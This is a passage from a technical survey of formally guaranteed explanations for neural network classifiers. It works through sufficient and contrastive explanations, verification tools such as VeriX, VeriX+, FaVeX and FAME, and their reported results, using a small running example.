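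Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, proposed explanations of this kind for classifiers that calculate the probability of a class from its features. One of their examples decides whether a university admits an applicant, using four yes-or-no features: work experience, a first application, a pass in the entrance exam and good grades. Its 16 possible decisions give three minimal sufficient explanations for an applicant who has all four:

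- work experience and good grades
- work experience, a first application and the exam
- a first application, the exam and good grades

Work experience and good grades are the smallest set of features that guarantees admission. Shih and colleagues find the same pair using a related definition, and conclude that these two features were the reasons for admission. That conclusion is too strong, because the classifier would also have admitted this applicant without work experience (with a probability of 61%) or without good grades (56%), against a threshold of 50%.

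### The deletion algorithm

Shih and colleagues first convert the whole classifier into a decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that makes such questions quick to answer but can grow exponentially with the number of features. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) avoids this conversion with a method that works for any model a solver can reason about, including a neural network.

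The algorithm starts with every feature held at its actual value and goes through them once. For each feature, it checks whether the prediction would still be guaranteed if that feature could vary along with those already freed. If so, it frees the feature; otherwise, it keeps the feature fixed. This takes n checks for n features.

The table gives the example network's lowest margin when some features can take any value between 0 and 1 and the rest stay fixed at their values in the input (0.5, 0.5, 1).

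| Free features | Exact | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| x2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| x3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| x1 and x2 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| x1 and x3 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| x2 and x3 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| All three | −0.6 | −1.6 |

Three runs of the algorithm produce three different explanations:

```
exact bounds, order x1, x2, x3
    free x1 (0.9)    free x2 (0.4)    hold x3 (−0.6)      {x3}

exact bounds, order x3, x1, x2
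    free x3 (0.4)    hold x1 (−0.1)   hold x2 (−0.1)      {x1, x2}

interval bounds, order x1, x2, x3
    free x1 (0.4)    hold x2 (−0.6)   hold x3 (−0.6)      {x2, x3}
```

One pass is enough because freeing more features enlarges the input set, which can never raise the lowest margin. If the algorithm can't free a feature when it first tries, it can't free it later, so with a complete verifier the result is always minimal.

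Interval bounds are sound, so {x2, x3} is sufficient, but it isn't minimal because x3 alone is enough. The algorithm kept x2 because the bounds were too loose to prove this.

The table also shows why a program can't test each feature separately and then free all those that pass. Freeing either x1 or x3 alone is safe, but with both free, the input (0, 0.5, 0) gives logits 0.4 and 0.5, so class b wins. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) state in *FAME* that, in general, two features can be irrelevant individually and critical together. This interaction also makes the result depend on the order in which the program frees features. Freeing x3 first lowers the margin to 0.4, which is too small to free x1 as well.

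*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied the deletion algorithm to image classifiers, with a limit on how much each freed pixel could change. Its tool, VeriX, measures how much altering each pixel changes the network's confidence, then tries to free the pixels with the least effect first. On handwritten digits of 784 pixels, this order gave explanations of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that choosing a good order is somewhat circular, because it requires knowing which features matter, which the explanation is supposed to reveal. The verifier proves that the chosen set is sufficient, but the order determines which of many sufficient sets the user sees.

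The choice of verifier matters about as much. When Wu and colleagues replaced the complete verifier with bound propagation alone, the average digit explanation grew from 181 to 331 pixels, while the time fell from 175 to 106 seconds. The guarantee held in both cases, but the extra 150 pixels reflect what bound propagation could not prove, so they are not evidence of what the network relies on. Later work has made the algorithm fast enough for larger networks.

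### Which changes would alter the answer

A person may also want to know what would have changed the prediction. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, a survey by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, defines a contrastive example as a set of features whose values can be altered to change the class while all other features stay fixed. A contrastive explanation is a contrastive example from which no feature can be removed without losing this property.

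In the table of exact margins, changing one feature alone can't make the margin negative. Changing x1 and x3 together can, and so can changing x2 and x3, but changing x1 and x2 can't. The contrastive explanations are therefore {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}.

These determine the sufficient explanations, because the following four statements about a set S are equivalent:

```
S is sufficient
no change to the features outside S alters the answer
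no contrastive explanation lies entirely outside S
S shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation
```

A minimal sufficient explanation is thus a minimal set that contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. In the example, the contrastive explanations are {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}. Since x3 belongs to both, {x3} is one such set. A set without x3 must include both x1 and x2, so {x1, x2} is the only other one.

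The relation also works in reverse. Taking one feature from {x3} and one from {x1, x2} gives the two contrastive explanations. For the university applicant, the three sufficient explanations imply that losing any one feature would not have led to rejection. Losing any two would have led to rejection, unless the two were the first application and the exam.

A feature therefore belongs to every minimal sufficient explanation exactly when changing it alone can alter the answer. Neither example has such a feature.

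Ignatiev and colleagues use the same relation to search for a smallest explanation. Their algorithm proposes a smallest set that meets every set of changes found so far, and asks the verifier whether it is sufficient. If it isn't, the counterexample supplies another set of changes to meet. In the example, a search could go as follows:

| Proposed explanation | Counterexample | Features that changed |
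|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 0) | x1, x2, x3 |
| x1 | (0.5, 0, 0) | x2, x3 |
| x2 | (0, 0.5, 0) | x1, x3 |
| x3 | None: proved sufficient | |

This took four checks, one more than the deletion algorithm needed, but in the worst case the number of checks grows exponentially. Computer scientists believe the problem would remain hard even if a verifier could answer every query instantly. Most tools for neural networks therefore compute only a minimal explanation.

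The deletion algorithm also yields some contrastive information without extra computation, because a complete verifier returns a counterexample for every feature that the algorithm keeps fixed. For a handwritten "1", Wu and colleagues could show which pixels VeriX kept fixed because changing them, along with the free pixels, could turn the answer into "8", "5" or "2". Many of these pixels are black background, where the absence of ink rules out another digit. But the counterexamples may change more features than necessary. When the algorithm tests whether it can free x3 in the first run above, the verifier might return (1, 0, 0), which changes all three features, although changing x1 and x3 would be enough.

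### Several explanations for one prediction

The explanations {x3} and {x1, x2} have no feature in common, yet both are correct. A person who saw only {x1, x2} might conclude that x3 played no part, although raising x3 from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the margin. Ignatiev and colleagues give a simpler example, a model that takes two whole numbers and outputs 2 if both are zero or less, and 1 otherwise. For the input (3, 2), either number alone guarantees the output 1. A sufficient explanation proves that its features are enough to guarantee the prediction, but not that the prediction depended on them or that other features would not have been enough.

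Listing every minimal explanation removes the ambiguity in these two examples, where the full list has only two entries. But such lists can be very long. Suppose a model takes 21 yes-or-no votes and follows the majority. If all 21 are "yes", any 11 of them form a minimal sufficient explanation, so the full list has 352,716 entries. A person would understand the model better from the rule "at least 11 of 21" than from any number of those entries.

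Summarizing the list of explanations also loses information. In the running example, listing only the features common to all explanations would produce an empty list. Listing the features that appear in at least one explanation would include all three, but would not show that x3 guarantees the prediction alone, while x1 and x2 guarantee it only together.

### How far the free features may move

The earliest definitions let free features take any value in their range. Wu and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary and unrealistic. If most pixels of a photograph can take any value, nearly all the resulting images are noise that no camera would produce. The explanation may then include a pixel just because it affects the prediction on some of those images.

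VeriX therefore adds a distance limit, ε. A set of features S is a robust explanation if

```
for every x:  if x agrees with v on S,
              and x differs from v by at most ε on the other features,
              then f(x) differs from f(v) by at most δ
```

For classifiers, δ is 0, so the class can't change. For models that predict a number, the user sets δ to the variation they will accept. Under the most common distance measure, each free feature can move by up to ε independently of the others.

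The example shows how strongly the answer depends on this limit. Each feature again stays between 0 and 1.

| Largest change allowed, ε | Minimal sufficient explanations |
|---|---|
| Below 0.467 | The empty set |
| From 0.467 to just below 0.9 | {x1}, {x2} and {x3} |
| From 0.9 to 1 | {x3} and {x1, x2} |

Holding x1 alone guarantees class a at ε = 0.6 but not at ε = 1. Below ε = 0.467 the prediction can't change, so no feature has to be held and the explanation is empty. Wu and colleagues saw the same effect on an image of a "0", where every pixel became irrelevant at ε = 1%. An explanation of this kind is incomplete without its ε. Wu and colleagues suggest colouring each pixel by the ε at which it becomes irrelevant, so that the user can see how the explanation changes with ε.

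In their main results, the pixels that were not held fixed could change in brightness by at most 5% for digits and 0.5% for traffic signs, which is about one level on the usual 256-level scale. At the 0.5% limit, an explanation shows which pixels must stay fixed to guarantee that almost invisible changes to all the others cannot change the predicted class. This is useful for studying fragility, but it may have little to do with what makes a sign recognisable.

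The limit also affects how VeriX compares with Anchors, a method that uses sampling to find features that are almost sufficient. Wu and colleagues pasted the features Anchors selected onto other images from the same data. Across 1,000 such changes per image, only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 traffic sign explanations preserved the prediction every time. They credit VeriX with 100%, but its guarantee covers only changes within ε, and most pasted backgrounds differ by far more than that. The experiment shows that sampling can miss failures, but not that VeriX's explanations would have passed the same test.

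A distance limit doesn't make the inputs realistic either. Most images in a small box around a photograph are the same photograph with faint noise added, and the box leaves out the same scene in shadow. An alternative is to restrict the input set with rules that hold in the data. Suppose x1 never exceeds x3 in the recorded data. If the proof assumes this rule, x1 alone is a sufficient explanation over the whole cube, because holding x1 at 0.5 keeps x3 at 0.5 or more, so a is at least 0.9 and b is at most 0.5. Without the rule, the explanation also had to include x2.

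The explanation is shorter because it only has to hold for inputs that follow the rule. It no longer mentions x3, although the network still uses x3, so it describes the network and the data together. It also no longer guarantees the prediction when an input breaks the rule. At (0.5, 1, 0), x1 still has its original value, but x3 is lower than x1 and the network predicts class b. Anyone who relies on such an explanation needs to check that new inputs follow the rule, just as Cheng and colleagues' proof about steering required a monitor in the car.

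### Regions instead of fixed values

A sufficient explanation covers only inputs that exactly match the original on the features it fixes. The explanation {x3} guarantees class a when x3 is 1, but it doesn't cover x3 = 0.99. Ranges cover more inputs than fixed values. In the example, the network predicts class a whenever x3 is above 0.6, whatever x1 and x2 are, and this range covers 40% of the cube. But ranges limit each feature separately, so they can't express that only the difference between x1 and x2 matters.

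Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, allow any logical formula over the features, provided that the network gives the same class to every input that satisfies it. The example has a simple one:

```
x1 − x2 < x3 + 0.4    and    x2 − x1 < x3 + 0.4
```

This formula covers every input for which the network predicts class a, which is 92.8% of the cube. Sufficient explanations, ranges and distance limits are special cases in which the formula has a restricted form.

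To find such formulas, Labbaf and colleagues use Craig interpolation, a technique from logic. A solver receives two statements that can't both be true, here "the input is (0.5, 0.5, 1)" and "class b ties or wins", and proves that they conflict. From that proof it extracts a condition on the features that follows from the first statement and still contradicts the second. When x1 is at least x2, the proof comes down to two inequalities:

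```
from the input:                   x1 − x2 − x3  ≤  −1
from "class b ties or wins":      x1 − x2 − x3  ≥  0.4
```

Any upper limit on x1 − x2 − x3 from −1 to just below 0.4 contradicts the second line, so each gives a valid explanation when combined with the mirror-image condition for x2 greater than x1. A limit of −1 covers only inputs where x3 is 1 and x1 equals x2, while requiring the expression to be less than 0.4 covers every input of class a. The same proof supports explanations of very different sizes, and interpolation algorithms differ in which one they produce.

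Labbaf and colleagues compared the three kinds of explanation on a network that predicts heart attack risk from 13 features. The table gives averages per prediction.

| | Features not fixed to one value | Equations and inequalities | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient explanation | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 s |
| Ranges | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 s |
| Space explanation | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 s |

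Space explanations were the quickest to compute because they needed only one proof. They also let every feature vary. The regions they covered consistently overlapped with those covered by the ranges, but neither contained the other.

A list of 51 conditions is hard to read. For one interpolation algorithm, removing every unnecessary condition shortened the formulas to 3.8 conditions on average but raised the time from 0.04 to 17 seconds. The same simplification timed out on two larger networks. Another option is to fix all but two features and plot the region for those two. In one such plot, high risk went with greater age and lower blood pressure. Doctors normally regard high blood pressure as the danger, although Labbaf and colleagues present the relation as resembling the real world. The formula is proven to hold for the network when the other features are fixed at one patient's values,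 but the network may have learned something false about patients.

Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) extended the method to deeper networks in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. They keep chosen ReLUs in the phase they have at the original input, which simplifies the proof, and add the conditions for those phases to the explanation so that it remains correct. The formulas can take up megabytes, compared with kilobytes for VeriX's explanations. The researchers argue that people can still interpret them, because a program can turn a formula into a picture within seconds. One such picture shows an image from the region with its pixels darkened as far as the guarantee allows, but this image is a single point in the region and shows little about the region's shape.

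A formula that covers more inputs can therefore be harder to understand. The most general formula describes exactly the inputs for which the network predicts a class, which amounts to restating the classifier. In the example, this formula is two short inequalities, but for a network with many linear pieces it could be as complicated as the network itself.

### Guarantees against one rival class

A sufficient explanation normally rules out every other class. If only one particular mistake matters, the explanation can rule out just that class. This never requires holding more features fixed and may require fewer, because any set of features that rules out every other class also rules out that one.

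Wang and colleagues designed their tool ViTaX for this purpose, but it reports the features that may change rather than those that must stay fixed. It ranks the features by how strongly each affects the rival's logit, measured by the gradient. It then looks for the longest list of features, starting from the top of the ranking, that can all change by up to ε while the predicted class's lowest possible logit stays above the rival's highest. Adding features can only widen the ranges of possible logits, so a binary search finds the end of the list in about ten checks for a digit image of 784 pixels. The result is a guarantee that even if the listed pixels change by up to ε, the rival's logit will stay below the predicted class's. The pixels left off the list form a sufficient explanation against that rival, within the same ε.

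ViTaX takes its list of pixels from a gradient-based ranking, which carries no guarantee. The proof only determines how far down the ranking the list can go, so a different ranking would highlight different pixels with an equally valid guarantee. The lists can still look convincing. For a "straight ahead" sign with "turn right" as the rival, ViTaX highlighted the side of the arrow's shaft where the head of a right-turn arrow would appear.

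Wang and colleagues count shorter lists as better, and report an average of 121 pixels for ViTaX on digits, compared with 472 for VeriX. The two counts measure opposite things, because ViTaX lets its 121 pixels change and fixes the other 663, whereas VeriX fixes its 472 and lets the other 312 change. At the same ε, VeriX's guarantee would be stronger, since it lets more pixels vary and rules out every other class.

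Their comparison of verifiers shows the same problem. The list averaged 130 pixels with an exact method and 111 with a faster approximate one. A verifier can prove less with looser bounds, so the list ends sooner, which is a simpler explanation than their suggestion that the approximation may lead the search to a smaller and more critical set. If shorter lists were better, a verifier that could prove nothing would get the best score, because its list would be empty. The length of the list is more useful as a sign of resilience, because a longer list means that the network can tolerate more simultaneous changes without switching to the chosen rival.

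## Computing guaranteed explanations for larger networks

The deletion algorithm runs one verifier query per feature, and any of these queries can take exponential time. An image of 32 by 32 pixels requires 1,024 queries. The queries also tend to get harder as the algorithm runs, because each freed feature enlarges the input set and can make more neurons unstable. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 32 minutes per image for VeriX on a traffic sign network with only 20 ReLUs.

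In practice, verifiers stop after a time limit and return "unknown". The deletion algorithm frees a feature only if it has a proof, so a feature stays in the explanation if its query times out. The explanation is still sufficient, but it may not be minimal. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) reports explanations for three handwritten digits on a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. The explanations averaged 452 of the 784 pixels. Each pixel was included because the verifier had failed to reach a verdict, not because it had found a counterexample, so the explanations reflect the verifier's limits more than the network's behaviour.

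### Better orders and fewer queries

VeriX+, the 2024 successor to VeriX, changes the order in which the program tries to free pixels. VeriX ranked pixels by how much the network's confidence fell when each was deleted or inverted, although its guarantee covers only changes of up to ε. VeriX+ lets one pixel at a time vary by up to ε and uses bound propagation to compute a lower bound on the predicted class's logit. It first tries to free the pixels that reduce this bound least.

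In the example, with ε = 1, logit a could fall to 0.4 if x3 varies but stays at 1.4 if x1 or x2 does. The program therefore tries x1 and x2 first and finds {x3}, the smallest explanation. The ranking works here even though it ignores logit b, the only logit that x1 and x2 affect.

De Palma and colleagues argue for ranking features by the margin instead, since the margin decides the prediction. The argument is sound, but the choice of ranking made little difference when they tested it on networks with 100 ReLUs. The better of their two margin-based orders gave explanations 8% smaller than VeriX+'s on CIFAR-10 and 1% smaller on traffic signs, but 7% larger on digits.

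VeriX+ also tests features in batches. It splits the ordered list in half and checks whether all the features in the first half can vary at once. If they can, one proof frees hundreds of pixels. If not, it splits that half again. In the example, one query frees x1 and x2 together and another shows that x3 must stay fixed, so the program needs two queries instead of three. With a complete verifier, batching never changes the result, because a batch passes exactly when each of its features would have passed in turn. Batching can take longer, though, because when no feature can be freed, it needs about one and a half times as many queries as testing features one at a time.

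Finally, VeriX+ checks the rival class with the highest logit first. Each query has to rule out every rival, so if the proof fails for that class, the program can skip the others.

The table gives averages for the first 100 test images, leaving out those whose prediction could not change at all. Every network has 20 ReLUs.

| Network | Pixels in image | Pixels fixed, VeriX | Pixels fixed, VeriX+ | Time, VeriX | Time, VeriX+ |
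|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 784 | 187 | 180 | 92 s | 28 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 784 | 106 | 101 | 439 s | 42 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 1,024 | 529 | 334 | 615 s | 150 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 1,024 | 569 | 356 | 1,898 s | 251 s |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1,024 | 589 | 466 | 438 s | 239 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1,024 | 665 | 554 | 1,617 s | 371 s |

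Batching accounts for most of the time saved. On the convolutional traffic sign network, checking the most likely rival class first cut the time from 1,898 to 1,313 seconds, batching then cut it to 394, and the new order finally cut it to 251.

The whole reduction in size came from the new order. If the solver never timed out, the explanations of 569 and 356 pixels for traffic signs were both minimal, so a minimal explanation can still be much larger than the smallest one possible.

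### Explanation size as a warning sign

Wu and colleagues found that wrong predictions need larger explanations. On one digit network, the average explanation had 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for wrong ones. They collected 1,000 predictions, half of them wrong, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the wrong ones from explanation size and the network's confidence. On predictions held back for testing, the classifier was right 82% of the time for digits and 73% for traffic signs.

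Guessing would score 50% on this sample, but errors are much rarer in practice. Suppose that 5% of predictions are wrong and that the digit classifier is 82% accurate on right and wrong predictions alike. Among 1,000 predictions, it would flag 41 of the 50 errors and also 171 correct answers. Because the classifier used both explanation size and confidence, its accuracy doesn't show how much size adds to confidence, which requires no extra computation. Explanation size probably helps identify errors for the same reason a small margin does: the closer a prediction is to changing, the more pixels the program has to fix.

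The same account fits another of their results. After training on adversarial examples, the digit network needed 128 fixed pixels for correct predictions, down from 177. Any network that tolerates larger changes needs fewer fixed pixels, whichever pixels it relies on, so the drop doesn't require Wu and colleagues' suggestion that the network had learned to rely on fewer, indispensable pixels.

Explanation size also helped to detect unfamiliar inputs. Wu and colleagues gave a digit-recognition network 300 digits, 300 CIFAR-10 photographs and 300 traffic signs, with the colour images cropped and converted to grey. Given a random digit and a random photograph, comparing their explanation sizes correctly identified the digit 93% of the time. With traffic signs in place of photographs, the figure was 98%. Comparing the network's confidence was less accurate in both cases.

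These are easy cases, because a digit looks nothing like a photograph. The test may also favour explanation size for a reason unrelated to what the network has learned. A black pixel can only get brighter, while a grey one can change by ε in either direction. Most of a digit image is black, so the same ε gives a digit a smaller input set than a photograph. Telling digits from unfamiliar handwriting would be a harder and more useful test.

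### Features the verifier cannot decide

Consecutive queries often differ by only one feature, so FaVeX, the program by De Palma and colleagues, saves time by reusing work. Each search for a counterexample starts from the most promising input of the previous search and varies only the new feature. Suppose that in the example FaVeX has freed x3 and found the counterexample (0, 0.5, 0) while testing x1. To test x2, it returns x1 to 0.5, leaves x3 at 0 and varies only x2, and it immediately finds the counterexample (0.5, 0, 0).

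FaVeX also starts each query from the cases into which branch and bound split the previous one. It stops batching once a feature tested on its own fails, because later batches rarely succeed. On a traffic sign network with 100 ReLUs, testing pixels singly took 688 seconds per image and testing them in batches took 477. Reusing the saved cases reduced this to 275 seconds, adding the narrower search reduced it to 55, and stopping batching early reduced it to 30. The explanations averaged 287 pixels in every version.

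For larger networks, De Palma and colleagues changed the definition of an explanation. Their version, which they call verifier-optimal, sorts features into those proved irrelevant, those with a counterexample, and those left undecided. It lets an undecided feature vary in all later queries, whereas a standard explanation fixes it for the rest of the run.

The example shows the effect with a verifier that uses only interval bounds and a search for counterexamples.

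| Feature tested | Standard explanation | Verifier-optimal explanation |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | Proved irrelevant | Proved irrelevant |
| x2 | Undecided, fixed from now on | Undecided, varies from now on |
| x3 | Counterexample when x1 also varies | Counterexample when x1 and x2 also vary |

Both versions end with {x2, x3}, but the counterexample is easier to find in the new one. The network predicts class b on 1% of the possible inputs when x1 and x3 vary, and on 7.2% when x2 varies as well. The query ends as soon as the search finds a counterexample, so the verifier doesn't spend time on a proof.

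De Palma and colleagues compared the two definitions on convolutional networks, using FaVeX for both. They averaged the results over ten images for the smaller network and three for the larger one.

| ReLUs | Images | Explanation | Pixels fixed | With a counterexample | Undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Digits (784 pixels) | Standard | 248 | 0 | 248 | 45 min |
| | | Verifier-optimal | 255 | 160 | 94 | 10 min |
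| 25,000 | CIFAR-10 (1,024 pixels) | Standard | 461 | 0 | 461 | 2.5 h |
| | | Verifier-optimal | 462 | 210 | 252 | 19 min |
| 230,000 | Digits (784 pixels) | Standard | 452 | 0 | 452 | 4.0 h |
| | | Verifier-optimal | 457 | 207 | 249 | 1.2 h |
| 230,000 | CIFAR-10 (1,024 pixels) | Standard | 731 | 0 | 731 | 7.1 h |
| | | Verifier-optimal | 733 | 467 | 266 | 1.8 h |

The new explanations are slightly larger. Once an undecided feature is free to vary, the verifier can rarely prove a later feature irrelevant, because the new query includes every input in the query it couldn't decide. This added only two pixels to the explanations on CIFAR-10 with the larger network, since the pixels most likely to be irrelevant came first in the order.

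What the 467 counterexamples prove depends on the 266 undecided pixels. The verifier has shown that fixing all 733 pixels guarantees the prediction. If the undecided pixels could also vary without changing the prediction, the other 467 would be a minimal explanation. This happens in the example, where x2 is irrelevant and {x3} is enough. But if the undecided pixels can change the prediction, some of them belong in the explanation, and a counterexample for one of the 467 may not depend on that pixel.

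De Palma and colleagues describe pixels with counterexamples as more important than undecided ones. The evidence doesn't support this as a general rule, because which group a pixel falls into also depends on the search. "Undecided" is best read as meaning that the verifier failed to settle the pixel. On digits with the larger network, testing pixels one at a time without the shortcuts found 142 counterexamples, whereas FaVeX found 207. On CIFAR-10, one order of testing found 467 and another found 513.

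That record is still better than presenting 731 time-outs as an explanation. In one digit image, the pixels with counterexamples formed a small group that suggested a recognisable change of digit, while the standard explanation covered much of the image.

The shortcuts helped less on the larger network. Compared with testing pixels one at a time, they cut the time by 44% on digits but only 5% on CIFAR-10, and the saved cases gave no clear benefit on either dataset. The network was also trained to be easy to verify, so an ordinary network of this size would probably leave more pixels undecided.

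### Freeing many features with one bound

FAME, the method that Boumazouza and colleagues introduced, frees many features at once by using a linear bound that covers their joint effect, which separate tests would miss. Linear relaxation gives a lower bound on each margin as a weighted sum of the features. The value of this bound at the original input is a budget, and each feature has a cost, which is the most it can lower the bound. A set of features A can vary together if, for every rival class i,

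```
budget_i  −  (sum of cost_ij over all features j in A)  >  0
```

In the example, the linear bound over the whole cube is g ≥ x3 − 0.6. At (0.5, 0.5, 1), the bound is 0.4, so it can fall by 0.4 before reaching zero. Freeing x1 and x2 doesn't lower it, because neither appears in it, but freeing x3 can lower it by 1. One calculation therefore frees x1 and x2 together and leaves {x3} as the explanation.

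Choosing the largest possible set A is a knapsack problem, which means packing as many items as possible without exceeding a weight limit. With two classes there is only one limit, and adding the features with the smallest weights first is optimal. With more classes, there is a separate limit for each class other than the predicted one, and the problem becomes NP-hard. FAME then uses a heuristic. It computes the largest fraction of any limit that each feature would use up, and repeatedly adds the feature for which that fraction is smallest.

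Suppose the budgets against two rivals are 10 and 20, and three features use (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3) of them. The largest share of either budget that each feature uses is then 40%, 70% and 30%, respectively. FAME frees the third feature and then the first, which together use (5, 11). Adding the second would raise the total to (12, 15) and exceed the first budget. In tests on digit and traffic sign networks, this shortcut came within nine pixels of the best possible choice on average and took about a tenth of the time.

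The bound is loose if it has to allow for every feature changing at once. FAME therefore also computes bounds that hold when at most m features change, and uses them to free at most m features. In the example, if only one feature can change, x1 and x2 differ by at most 0.5 and the bound improves to g ≥ x3 − 0.1, which raises the budget from 0.4 to 0.9. After freeing some features, FAME computes new bounds that allow those features and a limited number of others to change, and repeats this until it can't free any more.

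The result is minimal only relative to these bounds, so FAME can pass the remaining features to VeriX+ for an exact check. It first uses adversarial attacks to look for features that must stay fixed. It can identify many of these at once, because freeing more features never removes a counterexample.

Boumazouza and colleagues tested FAME on four of the VeriX+ networks. The table also includes the sizes Wu and colleagues reported for VeriX+ on the same networks with the same ε.

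| Network | Size, VeriX+ (Wu and colleagues) | Size, VeriX+ (new run) | Size, FAME then VeriX+ | Time, VeriX+ (new run) | Time, FAME alone | Time, FAME then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 180 | 280 | 224 | 14 s | 9 s | 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 101 | 160 | 114 | 57 s | 6 s | 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 334 | 313 | 333 | 56 s | 5 s | 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 356 | 338 | 322 | 185 s | 7 s | 138 s |

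Boumazouza and colleagues conclude that FAME consistently produces smaller explanations than VeriX+, but the evidence for this is weak. FAME's explanations were larger on the fully connected traffic sign network. On digits, the new run of VeriX+ gave much larger explanations than Wu and colleagues had reported, and FAME's explanations were between the two in size.

The evidence for speed is better. FAME alone took 7 seconds on the convolutional traffic sign network, and the exact check afterwards removed no pixels. Most of the 138 seconds spent on that network went to confirming that the explanation was already minimal. On the other three networks, the exact check removed fewer than nine pixels on average. A user who only needs a sufficient explanation can skip the check.

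FAME also handled a small residual network for CIFAR-10, on which exact methods ran out of time or memory. A single bound freed fewer than six of the 1,024 pixels, but repeated tightening freed 476 in about 32 minutes. Boumazouza and colleagues report an average of 241 for the full procedure, which adds a last attempt to free individual pixels, but they don't explain the drop. The extra attempt can't reduce the number of freed pixels, so the two averages may cover different images.

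On the largest CIFAR-10 network that each method explained, both FAME and FaVeX had to fix more than half of the image. Both methods provide guarantees for networks that earlier methods could not handle, but a guarantee that depends on most of the pixels gives a person little idea of why the network chose its answer.

### Proving explanations on a smaller network

Another way to save time is to make each query easier. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, merge neurons that behave alike on the input set. The smaller network returns a range for each logit that contains the original network's value. If the predicted class's range stays above every other class's range while some features vary, then varying those features doesn't change the original network's prediction either.

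When a proof fails on the smaller network, the program runs the original network on the counterexample. If the original network changes its answer, the feature must stay fixed. Otherwise the merging caused the failure, so the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. This approach, called abstraction and refinement, has long been used to verify software and hardware.

In the example, the program could replace both ReLUs with one merged neuron that covers both their ranges and counts twice in logit b. If only x1 varies, each ReLU is at most 0.5, so b is at most 1 and the network still predicts class a, which has a logit of 1.4. If x2 varies too, b could be as high as 2 and the proof fails. But at the suspected counterexample (1, 0, 1), the original network gives b = 1 and still predicts class a. The program therefore separates the two ReLUs and can then prove that x1 and x2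 can both vary without changing the prediction.

With enough time, this method reaches the same explanation as the deletion algorithm. It reduced the average time from 208 to 122 seconds on digits, from 31 to 20 minutes on CIFAR-10, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours on traffic signs.

The explanations were also smaller under a time limit. After 100 seconds, the digit explanations averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the standard method. A feature stays in the explanation until the program has tested it, so this difference reflects how far each program had got.

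Bassan and colleagues suggest that watching the explanation shrink as the network grows back to full size gives users more insight into the prediction. Every intermediate explanation is sufficient, so a user can stop early. But a pixel may leave the explanation only because the bounds have become tighter. The order in which pixels leave therefore reflects the progress of the proof and need not match their importance to the network.

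The experiments also tested sampling more fairly than the earlier test with pasted backgrounds did. The sampling method, Anchors, was much faster, taking about a second or less per image, but its explanations were sufficient for only 25% of digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of CIFAR-10 images.

### Fixing the phases of neurons

Kolárik and colleagues need only one proof per explanation. They simplify the proof by fixing some ReLUs in their original phases and adding the matching conditions to the formula.

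At the input (0.9, 0.2, 1), for instance, x1 is larger than x2. If the program fixes both ReLUs in their current phases, logit b becomes x1 − x2 and the proof needs no cases. The most general explanation it can then give is

```
x1 > x2    and    x1 − x2 < x3 + 0.4
```

This formula covers only half of the inputs for which the network predicts class a, since it leaves out those where x2 is larger. The method saves time by proving less, but the formula still defines exactly which inputs it covers.

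Fixing neurons can also make an explanation very narrow. At (0.5, 0.5, 1), the input to both ReLUs is exactly zero, which counts as inactive. Fixing both would add the conditions x1 ≤ x2 and x2 ≤ x1, so the explanation would cover only inputs where x1 = x2. Kolárik and colleagues therefore suggest leaving a neuron unfixed if its input is close to zero.

To choose the other neurons, they look for a small change to the input that alters the prediction. They fix the neurons whose phase is the same for the original and altered inputs, and leave the rest unfixed because those may matter for the change of class. This choice relies on one altered input, so it may miss neurons that matter for other changes, but the added conditions still keep the explanation correct.

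Another option is to tell the solver which phase of a neuron to try first. This doesn't restrict the explanation, and the solver can still consider the other phase. Kolárik and colleagues report that guiding every neuron is usually the best choice. With both techniques, they explained deep networks that earlier logic-based methods could not handle, in experiments on networks with up to 14 layers.

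### Networks designed to be cheap to explain

The remaining option is to change the model. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the results:

```
f(x) = β0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fn(xn)
```

With two classes, the sign of a neural additive model's output f determines the prediction. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find a smallest sufficient explanation for such a model, which is usually infeasible for an ordinary network.

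The method resembles FAME's budget, except that the features' worst-case effects add up exactly. A feature's worst-case effect is the most that its own network can move the score towards the other class. A verifier narrows down these effects, working on all the small networks in parallel, until the program can sort the features from smallest effect to largest. The program then frees as many features as possible in that order, using binary search to find where to stop, which takes about ten queries for 1,000 features.

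Suppose the score is x3 + 0.4 − |x1 − 0.5| − |x2 − 0.5| and the input is again (0.5, 0.5, 1). The score at this input is 1.4, and freeing x1, x2 and x3 can lower it by up to 0.5, 0.5 and 1 respectively. Freeing x1 and x2 can lower it by 1.0 in total, which leaves too little to free x3, so the explanation is {x3}. Freeing x3 first can also lower it by 1.0, and the remaining 0.4 isn't enough to free x1 or x2, so the explanation would be {x1, x2}. Both explanations are minimal, but starting with the features that can lower the score least guarantees the smallest one.

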